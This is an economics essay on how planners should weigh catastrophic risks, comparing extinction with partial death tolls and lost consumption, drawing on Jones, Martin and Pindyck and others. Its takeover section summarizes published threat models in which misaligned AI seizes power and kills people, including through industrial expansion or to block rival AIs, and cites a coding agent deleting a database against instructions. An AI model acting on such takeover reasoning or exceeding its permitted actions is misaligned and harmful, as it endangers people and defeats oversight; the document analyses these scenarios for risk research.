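The shortcut also assumes that spending reduces every kind of risk equally well. If a 1 percent rise in spending lowered the risk of extinction by 0.01 percent but the risk of smaller accidents by 0.03 percent, the result in the example would be 7.2 percent rather than 3.6. Smaller catastrophes could then justify most of the spending.

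Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the share of people it would kill. They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent risk of full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade. They assume that each catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then at least 5/9 of 1.85 percent, or about 1 percent.

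They propose a set of safety measures that would cost less than $400 billion and, they estimate, lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives on average. Even with a value of a statistical life of $7 million and a discount rate of 7 percent, the benefit is $646 billion. The AI part of the calculation may be too high, because Ord's estimate covers any loss of humanity's long-term potential, including losses that people could survive.

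Shulman and Thornley note that they exclude the benefit of preventing catastrophes that kill fewer than 5 billion people. This benefit could be large. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost.

### Where the rule breaks down

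The expected-loss rule depends on several assumptions, and some matter much more than others. The table uses the earlier example of a 10 percent chance of losing 20 percent of the population, with γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Expected loss from the smaller catastrophe | Tolerated extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Survivors give up AI and its faster growth | 2.4% | 2.5% |
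| Population recovers fully after 35 years | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Welfare rises with the square root of population | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| The disaster takes 20% of consumption and kills nobody | 0.1% | 4.8% |

The last row shows the largest change. Losing a fifth of consumption matters little to a planner with γ = 2 when the economy is growing by 10 percent a year, so φ can't simply replace ψ in the rule.

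Neither measure captures every kind of harm. Lashkari lists mass unemployment, concentrated political power and the loss of meaningful work as possible catastrophes that don't end in death. A rule based only on deaths would assign no loss to any of these or to permanent disempowerment.

The square root in the table stands for the view that each additional person adds less to welfare than the one before. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) shows how much the assumed relationship between population and welfare can matter. If AI doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the planner accepts a 52 percent risk of extinction when welfare is proportional to population, 36 percent when it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent when it levels off toward a ceiling. The logarithmic version is hard to interpret because, once welfare under extinction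 is set to zero, the accepted risk depends on whether the modeller counts people one by one or in billions.

Smaller catastrophes matter less compared with extinction if humanity recovers from them, but it may not. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, find that in standard population models, measures other than preventing extinction can also have lasting benefits, large enough to make these measures at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk. If populations behave as in these models, losing a fifth of humanity could do harm for a very long time.

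Smaller catastrophes can also happen more than once. Suppose the chance of a disaster that kills a fifth of the population is about 1 percent a month for ten years. The chance of at least one is 70 percent, so counting only the first gives an expected loss of 14 percent of the population. Counting repeats raises it to 21 percent.

Even when only the expected loss matters, the most severe outcomes can make it hard to estimate. An error of half a percentage point in the probability of extinction changes the expected loss twenty times as much as the same error in the probability of a disaster that kills 5 percent of people. Lashkari suggests that a planner who doesn't trust any single probability might use the worst plausible one. If estimates of expected loss ranged from 1 to 10 percent and averaged 3 percent, Jones's planner with γ = 2 would adopt AI based on the average, but the more cautious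 planner would use the 10 percent estimate and refuse.

Finally, the rule assumes that people learn nothing from a smaller catastrophe. Suppose the risk of extinction is 4 percent, and a separate accident with a 10 percent chance would lead society to halve that risk. Learning from the accident lowers the expected loss by only 0.2 percentage points, because the accident usually doesn't happen. But if every path to extinction began with an accident that killed a fifth of the population, and society then kept half of these accidents from leading to extinction, the expected loss would fall by 1.6 percentage points.

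## Are AI catastrophes likely to kill everyone or almost no one?

An extinction-only model is a good approximation if AI catastrophes kill either nearly everyone or almost no one. Catastrophes with survivors then add almost nothing to the expected loss, so the planner can leave out q × E[ψ]. Omitting this term leads to the wrong choice only when δ is below the cutoff δ* and δ + q × E[ψ] is above it. The model is therefore good enough when q × E[ψ] is small compared with the distance between δ and δ*.

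The debate about AI catastrophes that would kill many people but not everyone mostly concerns takeover, in which AI systems seize power against their developers' intentions. This debate has happened largely on blogs, and the probabilities people give are personal guesses.

### The case for two peaks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human, would kill everyone if people built it with anything like today's methods. In an online supplement, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they predict that the AI would most likely use up the Earth's resources in pursuit of some goal, killing humans as a side effect. They don't claim to be certain, and compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison but whom a brilliant doctor might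 still save.

The online essay *But why would the AI kill us* adds a second motive for an AI to kill people. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Killing people could be easier than defending against whatever they build next.

Analogies with animals do little to settle this question. Transformer's *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares can't explain why humans keep monkeys around. *But why would the AI kill us* answers a similar point about cows by noting that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented. But horses didn't die out, so an AI that treated people as people treated horses would leave a much smaller population alive, which is the middle outcome that the two-peak view rules out.

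If almost every takeover ends in extinction, the other peak is made up of futures with no takeover, where people contain whatever else goes wrong. John-Clark Levin argued for both peaks in a 2026 post. He puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions at 29 percent, the chance that it kills less than 1 percent of people at 63 percent, and the chance of anything in between at 8 percent.

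One of his reasons is that people would fight desperately against an AI that began to make the planet uninhabitable. The AI would then either lose or have a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die while the rest survived, the AI would have to care about people enough to avoid wiping them out, but not enough to avoid killing billions.

Levin also expects defenses to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they run out of capacity, and then the death rate can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. He expects human defenses against a hostile superintelligence either to stop the threat early or to collapse completely.

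In his third argument, Levin compares AI takeovers to airliner accidents. Most of these accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few kill around half of the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles causes a crash that severe. Similarly, he thinks few combinations of AI capabilities and goals would kill about half of humanity, especially if the AI quickly became powerful enough to kill everyone many times over.

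The airliner comparison has a weakness, because everyone on board is in the same crash, while humanity is spread across the planet. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), by Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, describes a project that looked for ways AI could cause extinction. The team found that extinction was possible but would be extremely hard to cause, because people are so numerous, dispersed and adaptable. Even a nuclear war that used every warhead in the world would probably leave survivors.

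Vermeer's argument gives only limited support for outcomes between almost no deaths and extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he says a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But under the expected-loss rule, a loss of 99.99 percent is practically the same as a loss of 100 percent. Nuclear war matters more for the rule because it could kill a large share of humanity, but far less than 99 percent.

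### How many people would a takeover kill?

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of deaths from a takeover. If misaligned AI takes over, he expects about half of the people alive to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. He calls these "pretty low-effort notes", but he explains how he reached the numbers.

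The biggest danger in AI catastrophes is industrial expansion. An AI with complete power and no reason to spare people would probably kill them as a by-product of building factories and collecting energy. But to spare them, it would probably have to delay its expansion by less than a month and give up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive might therefore be enough to save them. The AI could get such a preference from its training, or it might expect to trade with aliens who care what happens to humans.

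The estimate combines three ways for people to die:

- **Industrial expansion.** There is an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight reason isn't enough. The AI might be too impatient, for example, or unable to slow down because it is competing with other AIs. Together these give about a 70 percent chance that people are safe from the expansion. After some smaller adjustments, there is a 25 percent chance that it kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance of extinction.
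- **A wish to kill or drastically alter people.** This adds an 8 percent chance of mass deaths, including a 4 percent chance of extinction.
- **The takeover itself.** Provided that industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the fight for power kills about 25 percent of people on average and has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

These add up to roughly a 25 percent chance of extinction. In the other 75 percent of cases, about 35 percent of people die, which adds about 25 percentage points to the expected share killed. About half of the expected deaths therefore come from takeovers that leave survivors, and a model that counted only extinction would leave them out.

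The most important input is the 85 percent chance that AI would care at least slightly. A commenter on the post puts that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Combined with Redwood Research's 20 percent chance that slight caring isn't enough, the commenter's estimate gives people about a 10 percent chance of being safe from industrial expansion. That is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect, so much of the disagreement about the shape of the distribution is about how likely AI is to care at all, which nobody knows how to measure.

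Even if sparing people took only a billionth of all reachable resources, that could still be an enormous amount, and an AI that always wanted more of something else, however much it already had, might not give it up. The argument that an AI would spare people because doing so takes so small a share of resources works best for an AI that gets less and less out of extra resources, as people do in Jones's model when γ is above 1.

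Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* An AI could care about people slightly, they argue, and still treat them terribly because its other goals would distort the caring. It might edit people into a form it preferred, or digitize their brains and leave them in a simulation that one person could come to rule forever. They offer these scenarios as illustrations, but predict that AI won't care about people at all.

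Many of these futures have survivors, so they don't support the claim that everyone dies. But the survivors might lose most of what makes life worth living. There could then be many intermediate outcomes when severity is measured by deaths, but almost none when it is measured by welfare. Redwood Research deals with part of this problem by counting people as dead if the AI changes them drastically without their consent.

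The severity of a catastrophe also depends on when people die. AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself. It could wait instead. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI with permanent control would have billions of years to carry out its plans. A takeover that ended in extinction might therefore kill almost nobody in its first decade. A planner who discounts the future would count this as a middle-sized loss, even though everyone eventually dies. At a 1 percent discount rate, and if wellbeing would otherwise have stayed constant, extinction after 50 years destroys about 61 percent as much welfare as immediate extinction.

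Levin and Redwood Research also make different assumptions about how strong the AI is when it acts. Levin imagines a superintelligence that could easily kill everyone. Redwood Research thinks a weaker AI might kill a larger share of people in the takeover itself, because it couldn't be confident of winning otherwise. A stronger one could safely leave people alone, and might even use some of them as allies for a while. Failed attempts could also kill many people before any AI succeeded, particularly if several rogue systems were trying.

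Levin adds that a rogue AI might not behave rationally. He says that when current systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona, so calculations about which treatment of humans would take the fewest resources may be irrelevant. He takes this as a reason to expect more extinction. But an erratic AI might also attack too early and lose, which would make catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone more likely.

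### Disasters without a takeover

Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that the risk of extinction depends on three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. AI could cause serious harm in that period, and none of Levin's arguments about resistance and extermination would apply, because there would be no superintelligence to resist.

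People could use an AI to cause mass deaths even if the AI worked as intended. Military systems could misread each other and turn a minor clash into a war. Automated systems could shut down electricity or hospitals across several countries without any aim of gaining control. These disasters could be very large, but each would have to spread very widely to kill everyone.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the steps between an AI failure and human extinction. The failure has to do serious harm in the real world, the harm has to spread, attempts to stop it have to fail, and humanity has to be unable to survive or recover. Evidence for one step isn't evidence for the next, so a good argument that AI could cause a global disaster isn't enough to show that it could cause extinction.

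A disaster can stop at any of these steps, but that doesn't guarantee that many disasters will be of intermediate severity. Suppose four safeguards stand between an AI failure and extinction. If each independently stops half of the failures that reach it, then out of 16 failures, 8 stop at the first safeguard, 7 stop at a later one and 1 gets past all four. If the safeguards instead hold or fail together, 15 failures could stop at the first one and 1 could get past all four. The chance of extinction is the same in both cases, but only the first case includes disasters of intermediate severity.

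Levin's example of hospitals that suddenly run out of capacity is one reason to expect safeguards to fail together. Another is that many institutions may come to rely on the same AI models, so that one fault affects all of them at once. The main reason to expect the opposite is that a failure that disables one country's power grid and hospitals doesn't automatically disable every other country's, and people elsewhere could disconnect their systems or send help. The two-peak view therefore seems stronger for a hostile superintelligence, which could deliberately attack the remaining defenses, than for an accident.

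### Putting a price on each disaster

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, look at what researchers have actually described. In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, they searched 130 works for scenarios in which people lose control of AI. They found 40, but only 12 described the outcome clearly enough for them to estimate its cost in dollars. They sort such events into three grades:

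- **Deviation** covers failures that people can easily contain, such as a coding agent that deletes a company's database after the user has told it to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers severe damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** covers permanent harm on the largest scale, such as extinction.

The line between the first two grades is about $1.4 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues based it on a 2011 US government assessment that treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, and adjusted that figure for inflation. Of the 12 scenarios, none falls below this line, 8 are Bounded, and 4 are Strict.

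| Scenario | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Average of two methods |
| Pandemic that kills 25–35% of people | $120 trillion | $50,000 per death |
| Decades of economic dislocation | $16.7 trillion | Fall in output during the Great Depression |
| Pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion | Economic cost of Covid-19 |
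| Paralysis of US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Hurricane damage, scaled up to the whole country |
| Conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | Disruption to trade |
| Blackouts in the US and Europe | $2.3 trillion | Value of the missing electricity |
| More anxiety disorders in the US | $6.3 billion a year | Medical costs |
| Theft by hacking | $3 billion | Assumed amount stolen |

Eight of the 12 scenarios are in the Bounded grade, the middle of the severity range, but they cost about $21.5 trillion each on average, or 4 percent of the cost of extinction. If all 12 scenarios were equally likely, the Bounded ones would make up only 7 percent of the expected cost, mostly from the pandemic that kills 25 to 35 percent of people. Bounded disasters would have to be about 25 times as likely as extinction to account for half of the expected cost. That is possible, but Stix and colleagues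 don't estimate probabilities, and the number of scenarios in each grade depends on what researchers choose to write about.

Stix and colleagues' chart makes the middle of the range look more important than their dollar estimates suggest. It has separate axes for severity and persistence but uses the same dollar estimate for both, so the second axis adds no information. The scale is also logarithmic, so the $3 billion theft scores 64 out of 100, the worse pandemic 96, and extinction 100.

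The dollar value placed on extinction is itself very low, at $543.5 trillion, the average of two estimates. One, from 2004, is the legal scholar Richard Posner's figure of $600 trillion, based on a value of $50,000 per life. At that value, $600 trillion covers 12 billion lives, about 4 billion more than there are people alive today. The other is the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, on the grounds that all of it would be lost.

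World output is about $14,000 per person per year, so $50,000 is less than four years' worth. Jones's $10 million is about 118 years of US output per person. The same ratio applied worldwide gives about $1.6 million per life, so the extinction of 8 billion people would cost around $13,000 trillion, 24 times the Playbook's figure.

The cost estimates for some of the smaller disasters are also too low. The $5.5 trillion estimate for a US-China conflict covers trade disruption but not the direct costs of the fighting. The estimate for a Covid-scale pandemic includes lost output but not deaths, while the estimate for the worse pandemic includes only deaths. The dollar figures are therefore more useful for showing how widely the scenarios vary than for deciding how much weight to give any one of them.

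Some laws cover events far smaller than extinction. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires AI developers to report certain cases of loss of control, as Stix and colleagues note. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damages. Another US statute gives no numerical threshold and defines global catastrophic risk as events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

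An extinction-only model is no use to a regulator who enforces these laws. But 50 deaths are about six billionths of the world's population, so events near the legal threshold would have to be extraordinarily common to affect the planner's expected loss. The intermediate catastrophes that matter for Jones's cutoff are therefore far more severe than the legal threshold.

### When one probability is good enough

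Levin and Redwood Research imply different answers about whether intermediate death tolls matter. Levin's estimates cover all futures with superintelligence, while Redwood Research's apply only if AI takes over, so they must be converted to the same basis before they can be compared. Levin calculates that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average. This is consistent with a 37 percent chance of takeover, made up of a 29 percent chance that nearly everyone dies and an 8 percent chance of an intermediate death toll, if that intermediate toll averages half of humanity. The chance of extinction or something close to it, given a takeover, is then 29/37, or 78 percent.

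Suppose the chance of a takeover is 12 percent, and the planner's limit on expected loss is 4.9 percent, Jones's cutoff for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth. With Levin's split, the expected loss is 9.4 percent from extinction alone and 10.7 percent with the other deaths included, so the planner rejects AI either way. With Redwood Research's split, the chance of extinction is 3 percent, so a planner who counts only extinction would adopt AI. Counting everyone who dies doubles the expected loss to 6 percent, so the planner would reject AI.

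| | Levin | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction, given takeover | 78% | 25% |
| Average share killed, given takeover | 89% | 50% |
| Highest acceptable chance of takeover, counting extinction only | 6.3% | 19.6% |
| Highest acceptable chance of takeover, counting all deaths | 5.5% | 9.8% |

With Levin's split, leaving out the intermediate outcomes gives the wrong answer only if the chance of takeover is between 5.5 and 6.3 percent. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough for such a narrow range to matter much, so a single probability is good enough. With Redwood Research's split, leaving them out gives the wrong answer if the chance is anywhere between 9.8 and 19.6 percent, which is far too wide a range to ignore.

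A modeller could also make the opposite mistake and treat every takeover as extinction. The planner would then refuse any chance of takeover above 4.9 percent. That limit is nearly right using Levin's figures, but it is only half the correct limit using Redwood Research's.

Catastrophes of intermediate severity can decide a close case even if they add little to the expected loss. Levin's 29 percent chance of near-total extinction happens to equal Jones's cutoff for γ = 2 when AI brings 10 percent growth and halves the death rate. Intermediate catastrophes add about 4 percentage points to the expected loss, which is enough for the planner to reject AI.

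These calculations assume that survivors live as well as they would have without a takeover, which is hard to believe. If life under AI rule were worth half as much, the highest acceptable chance of takeover would fall from 9.8 to 6.5 percent with Redwood Research's split. With Levin's, it would fall only from 5.5 to 5.2 percent, because he expects so few survivors.

Neither Levin nor Redwood Research tries to estimate deaths from human misuse or ordinary accidents, so intermediate death tolls could have a substantial probability overall even if takeovers tend to kill almost everyone or almost no one. With Levin's split and a 4 percent chance of takeover, the expected loss is 3.6 percent, and the planner adopts AI. Adding a separate 10 percent chance of a disaster that kills a fifth of the population would raise the expected loss to 5.6 percent, and the planner would not adopt AI.

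## How does losing lives compare with losing consumption?

A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would probably make the survivors poorer too. To judge such a disaster, a planner has to measure deaths and lost consumption in the same unit. Martin and Pindyck do this by asking how large a fall in a person's consumption would be as bad as that person's death.

### Turning a death into a fall in consumption

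Under CRRA utility without the constant ū, deaths can appear to improve welfare. With γ = 2, utility is −1/C, so a person who consumes 1 has a utility of −1. A population of such people has negative total welfare, and killing half of them would raise that total.

Jones avoids this by adding a constant, ū, to utility and setting the utility of death to zero. Martin and Pindyck show why zero doesn't work without ū. Suppose someone lives for two periods and consumes 1 in each. If their consumption fell by 75 percent in the second period, their utility in that period would drop from −1 to −4, a loss of 3. Most people would still choose this over dying, so death must lower utility by more than 3. But if death set utility in the second period to zero, it would raise utility by 1.

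Another option is to measure utility from the lowest consumption that makes life tolerable, much as Growiec and Prettner do with subsistence. Martin and Pindyck see no obvious way to choose that level. Their caution seems sensible because this choice explains most of the gap between Growiec and Prettner's cutoff and Jones's.

Instead, they work out the cost of death from the VSL. Let u(w) be the utility of a living person with lifetime consumption w, and v(w) the utility that society counts if the person is dead and their wealth has passed to others. For someone with almost no risk of dying,

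VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / u′(w)

The top of the fraction is the utility lost by dying, and the bottom is the utility of one more dollar, so the result is the loss in dollars. Most studies find a VSL of 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption. Call this multiple s. Martin and Pindyck use s = 7, which is about $11 million for an average American. Replacing the VSL with s × w gives

v(w) = u(w) − s × w × u′(w)

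With CRRA utility, the right side equals the utility of a living person who consumes only ε × w, where

ε = [s(γ − 1) + 1]^(1/(1−γ))

With s = 7 and γ = 2, ε is 1/8, so death is as bad as an 87.5 percent fall in consumption. A dead person now counts as −8 and a living one as −1. Killing half the population therefore lowers average welfare from −1 to −4.5, and the model no longer treats mass death as an improvement. (Martin and Pindyck take no position on whether more births would be good.)

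A higher γ makes the equivalent fall in consumption smaller, because each cut hurts more while the loss from death stays tied to the VSL. The formula gives a fall of 74 percent for γ = 3 and 64 percent for γ = 4. The 2020 draft of the paper gives 73 and 58 percent, which don't match its formula.

### From one death to many

If a catastrophe kills a share ψ of the population, the equally bad fall in everyone's consumption is

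1 − [1 + s(γ − 1)ψ]^(1/(1−γ))

| Share killed (ψ) | Equivalent fall in consumption, γ = 2 | Equivalent fall in consumption, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6% |
| 5% | 26% | 21% |
| 10% | 41% | 31% |
| 20% | 58% | 42% |
| 50% | 78% | 56% |
| 100% | 87.5% | 64% |

The 5 percent row is close to the death rate of the 1918 flu in Europe and the United States.

The same method compares the loss from killing a share of people with the loss from cutting everyone's consumption by that share. With γ = 2, the ratio of the first loss to the second is s × (1 − share). Killing 10 percent of people is 6.3 times as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 10 percent. At 50 percent the ratio is 3.5, and above about 86 percent the cut in consumption is worse.

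Killing everyone is still a finite loss of 7 units of utility per person, however the deaths come about. The loss from falling consumption (C) has no limit, because −1/C goes to minus infinity as C approaches zero. If a modeller represented extinction as zero consumption, even a tiny chance of it would justify almost any sacrifice to prevent it.

The finite loss also strangely implies that a 90 percent fall in consumption with no deaths is worse than extinction. An eighth of average US consumption is about $5,100 a year, and billions of people live on less without being better off dead. Jones's version has the same problem, since with γ = 2 utility reaches zero at a seventh of today's consumption. Both models suit moderate losses better than a collapse in living standards.

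### What people would pay to avoid each kind of disaster

Martin and Pindyck then calculate willingness to pay (WTP), again as a permanent share of consumption. They set γ = 3 and s = 7 and assume consumption grows 2 percent a year. In their model, catastrophes that kill people and those that reduce consumption occur independently, and either kind can happen more than once.

| | Low-risk case | High-risk case |
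|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Every 50 years, killing 4% on average | Every 25 years, killing 4% on average |
| Consumption disasters | Every 13 years, costing 12% on average | Every 3.4 years, costing 5% on average |
| WTP to avert pandemics | 10% | 18% |
| WTP to avert consumption disasters | 23% | 31% |
| WTP to avert both | 28% | 38% |

The last row applies Martin and Pindyck's formula to these two cases. The figures for consumption disasters come from historical falls in GDP, which the model treats as permanent. They note that countries have regained about half of the lost output on average, so the 23 and 31 percent figures are probably too high.

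The formula for pandemics shows how the two risks interact:

(1 − w)^(1−γ) = (r − a + dm) / (r − a + m)

Here w is WTP, r is the rate at which the planner discounts future consumption (8 percent), and m is the average share of people killed per year (4 percent every fifty years, or 0.08 percent). d is the weight on a dead person relative to a living one, which is 15 when γ = 3, and a is the yearly cost of consumption disasters after adjusting for risk aversion, about 3 percent. In the low-risk case, the right side is 6.2/5.08, or 1.22, and w is about 9.5 percent. Without consumption disasters, a is zero and w falls to 6.3 percent.

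Consumption disasters therefore account for about a third of what people would pay to avert pandemics. Economists call this effect background risk, meaning that the threat of one disaster changes the value of preventing another. Martin and Pindyck put this share at 40 percent in the low-risk case and 35 percent in the high-risk case, though their formula gives 34 and 36 percent. They also find that pandemics account for 13 and 17 percent, respectively, of what people would pay to avert consumption disasters.

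As in Jones's model, only the average share of people killed matters for deaths, but for lost consumption the severity of each disaster matters too. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) compare a climate catastrophe that comes every 250 years and cuts consumption by 20 percent with bioterrorism that comes every 25 years and cuts it by 3 percent. With γ = 2, people would pay almost the same to avert either, 4.8 percent of consumption for the climate catastrophe and 4.7 percent for bioterrorism. With γ = 4, they would pay 18 percent for the climate catastrophe and only 8 percent for bioterrorism. A rare but severe economic disaster caused by AI would presumably follow the same pattern as the climate catastrophe.

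### Does a death cost less when people are richer?

Martin and Pindyck keep the value of a statistical life at seven times lifetime consumption however rich people become. With γ = 2, each death then reduces utility by 7/C units, so doubling consumption halves the loss. In Jones's model, the loss is 7 − 1/C, which rises as people get richer.

This goes back to the conflict that Lashkari points out between γ and estimates of the VSL's income elasticity, the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1 percent. Differentiating the VSL formula gives

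income elasticity = γ + w × [u′(w) − v′(w)] / [u(w) − v(w)]

If a dollar is worth at least as much to a living person as to a dead person's heirs, the second term can't be negative, so the elasticity must be at least γ. But Kaplow (2005) points out in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion* that VSL studies estimate the elasticity at only 0.5 to 0.6. He finds that even a γ below 1 is hard to reconcile with these studies.

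Martin and Pindyck's elasticity is 1. With γ = 2, they get a value this low only because their formula for v(w) makes an extra dollar eight times as valuable after its owner dies. This contradicts their stated assumption that a dollar is worth more to the living.

This affects their results on background risk. Suppose death instead has a fixed utility, as in Jones's model, and nothing else changes in the low-risk case. People would then pay 20 percent of consumption to avert pandemics if there were no consumption disasters, but only 14 percent if there were, because people who expect to be poorer give up a smaller share of their consumption for safety. Adding pandemics would also slightly lower what people would pay to avert consumption disasters. People would still pay a lot to avoid pandemics, but each risk would no longer raise the value of averting the other.

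The choice matters even more for AI. Jones's cutoff for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth is 4.9 percent. If the utility lost in death shrank with growth, as it does in Martin and Pindyck's model, and a year of life today were still worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model, the cutoff would be 33 percent. The planner would accept the higher risk because AI would soon make people so rich that they would lose very little utility by dying.

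Martin and Pindyck's elasticity of 1 fits the VSL studies better than Jones's, which is about 2.2 at today's consumption. But their version implies that people a hundred times richer would lose only a hundredth as much utility by dying, which is hard to believe, so Jones's seems safer for comparing futures with very different growth rates.

### Can the VSL measure mass death?

The VSL comes from choices about small risks, but Martin and Pindyck reply that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. They use the VSL to set s and then calculate the loss from large catastrophes directly. With γ = 2, someone facing certain death would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption, rather than seven lifetimes' worth, which is more than anyone has.

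Even 87.5 percent may be too high. Martin and Pindyck cite a study by Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour that estimated a VSL of $8.4 million but found that people would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death. An average American's lifetime consumption is about $1.6 million, so the model predicts a payment of about $1.4 million, about three times the study's figure.

For AI, how well the value of a statistical life (VSL) applies depends on how much risk the planner is considering. A 5 percent chance of extinction gives each person a 5 percent chance of dying, close to the model's 4 percent death rate for an average pandemic. Using the VSL at that level of risk requires little extrapolation, but it is harder to defend for cutoffs of 30 percent or more.

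Another objection is that the total is too large. With s = 7, the lives of everyone in the United States are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the $800 trillion present value of US GDP over the next forty years. Martin and Pindyck accept that adding up individual VSLs overstates what society would pay when many lives are at stake, and they check their results with lower values of s. At s = 3, people would pay about 4 percent of consumption to avert pandemics in the low-risk case and 9 percent in the high-risk case, roughly half as much as before. That is still $0.5 to $1.3 trillion a year for the United States, compared with a 2018 budget of about $8 billion for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

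For American lives to be worth only forty years of GDP, s would have to be about 1.9. With γ = 2, death would then be as bad as a 66 percent fall in consumption, and killing a tenth of the population would be as bad as a 16 percent fall for everyone, instead of 41 percent. Some evidence points to values this low. Martin and Pindyck mention a study of soldiers' re-enlistment decisions that implies a VSL of only $3 to $4 million. But extinction would also eliminate all production after the first forty years, so forty years of GDP isn't a natural limit on the loss.

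The planner accepts more risk from AI when life is valued less. If a year of life were worth three years of consumption instead of Jones's six, the cutoff for γ = 2 would rise from 4.9 to 8.7 percent.

### Why the benefits of averting disasters don't add up

People can't pay their full WTP for every risk at once. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck start with two disasters that are certain to happen at a future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption. With γ = 2 and no discounting, people would give up 40 percent of their consumption now and at that date to avert one disaster, but only 60 percent to avert both. (If only one disaster threatened them, they would give up 33 percent, which is background risk again.)

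Suppose that averting each disaster costs 35 percent of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because averting either disaster alone is worth 40 percent. But once people have paid for the first, the second is worth only 33 percent of what they have left. Welfare is −4.62 if they avert one disaster, −4.73 if they avert both, and −5 if they avert neither, so the best choice is to avert only one.

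For disasters that arrive at random and reduce consumption, they derive a general rule, which they summarize as "benefits add, costs multiply". If w is the WTP to avert a disaster and τ is the share of consumption that averting it costs, define

G = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

Society should avert the set of disasters with the highest score, where

score = (1 + sum of the Gs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

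One of their examples has γ = 2 and three disasters. People would pay 50 percent of consumption to avert disaster A, and averting it costs 33 percent, so G = 1 and K = 0.5. They would pay 37.5 percent to avert either B or C, and averting each costs 20 percent, so G = 0.6 and K = 0.25 for each.

| Disasters averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| B or C | 1.28 |
| A | 1.33 |
| A and either B or C | 1.39 |
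| All three | 1.37 |
| B and C | 1.41 |

If society can avert only one disaster, it should avert A, but the best overall plan does not include averting it. Choosing the most valuable project first and then adding others therefore gives the wrong answer. This problem does not arise with log utility (γ = 1), where society should avert every disaster for which the benefit exceeds the cost.

Paying for some small projects can also make others no longer worth paying for. If people would pay 2 percent of consumption to avert any one of many disasters, and averting each costs 1.5 percent, a planner with γ = 2 averts only 17 of them. Jones estimates how much to spend on AI safety by looking at AI alone, so the estimates could be too high for a society that also has to pay to prevent pandemics and wars.

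The rule no longer works once some disasters kill people, so the planner has to compare total welfare for every combination of disasters it could avert. Pindyck and Martin (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, do this for nuclear terrorism and a severe pandemic. With γ = 2, people would pay 15 percent of consumption to avert nuclear terrorism, 27 percent to avert the pandemic and 36 percent to avert both. If averting each one costs 5 percent, society should avert both. But with γ = 4 and s = 3, it should avert only nuclear terrorism, because the lower value of life makes preventing the pandemic less worthwhile.

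### When one disaster kills and impoverishes

Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that nuclear terrorism would both kill people and damage the economy, but they treat it as purely economic. They treat pandemics as killing people without affecting the survivors' consumption. After Covid-19 began, they noted that a serious pandemic can also make survivors poorer and that their model could allow for this. An AI catastrophe could easily both kill people and make survivors poorer. If it shut down power and transport, for example, people might die because the economy had stopped working.

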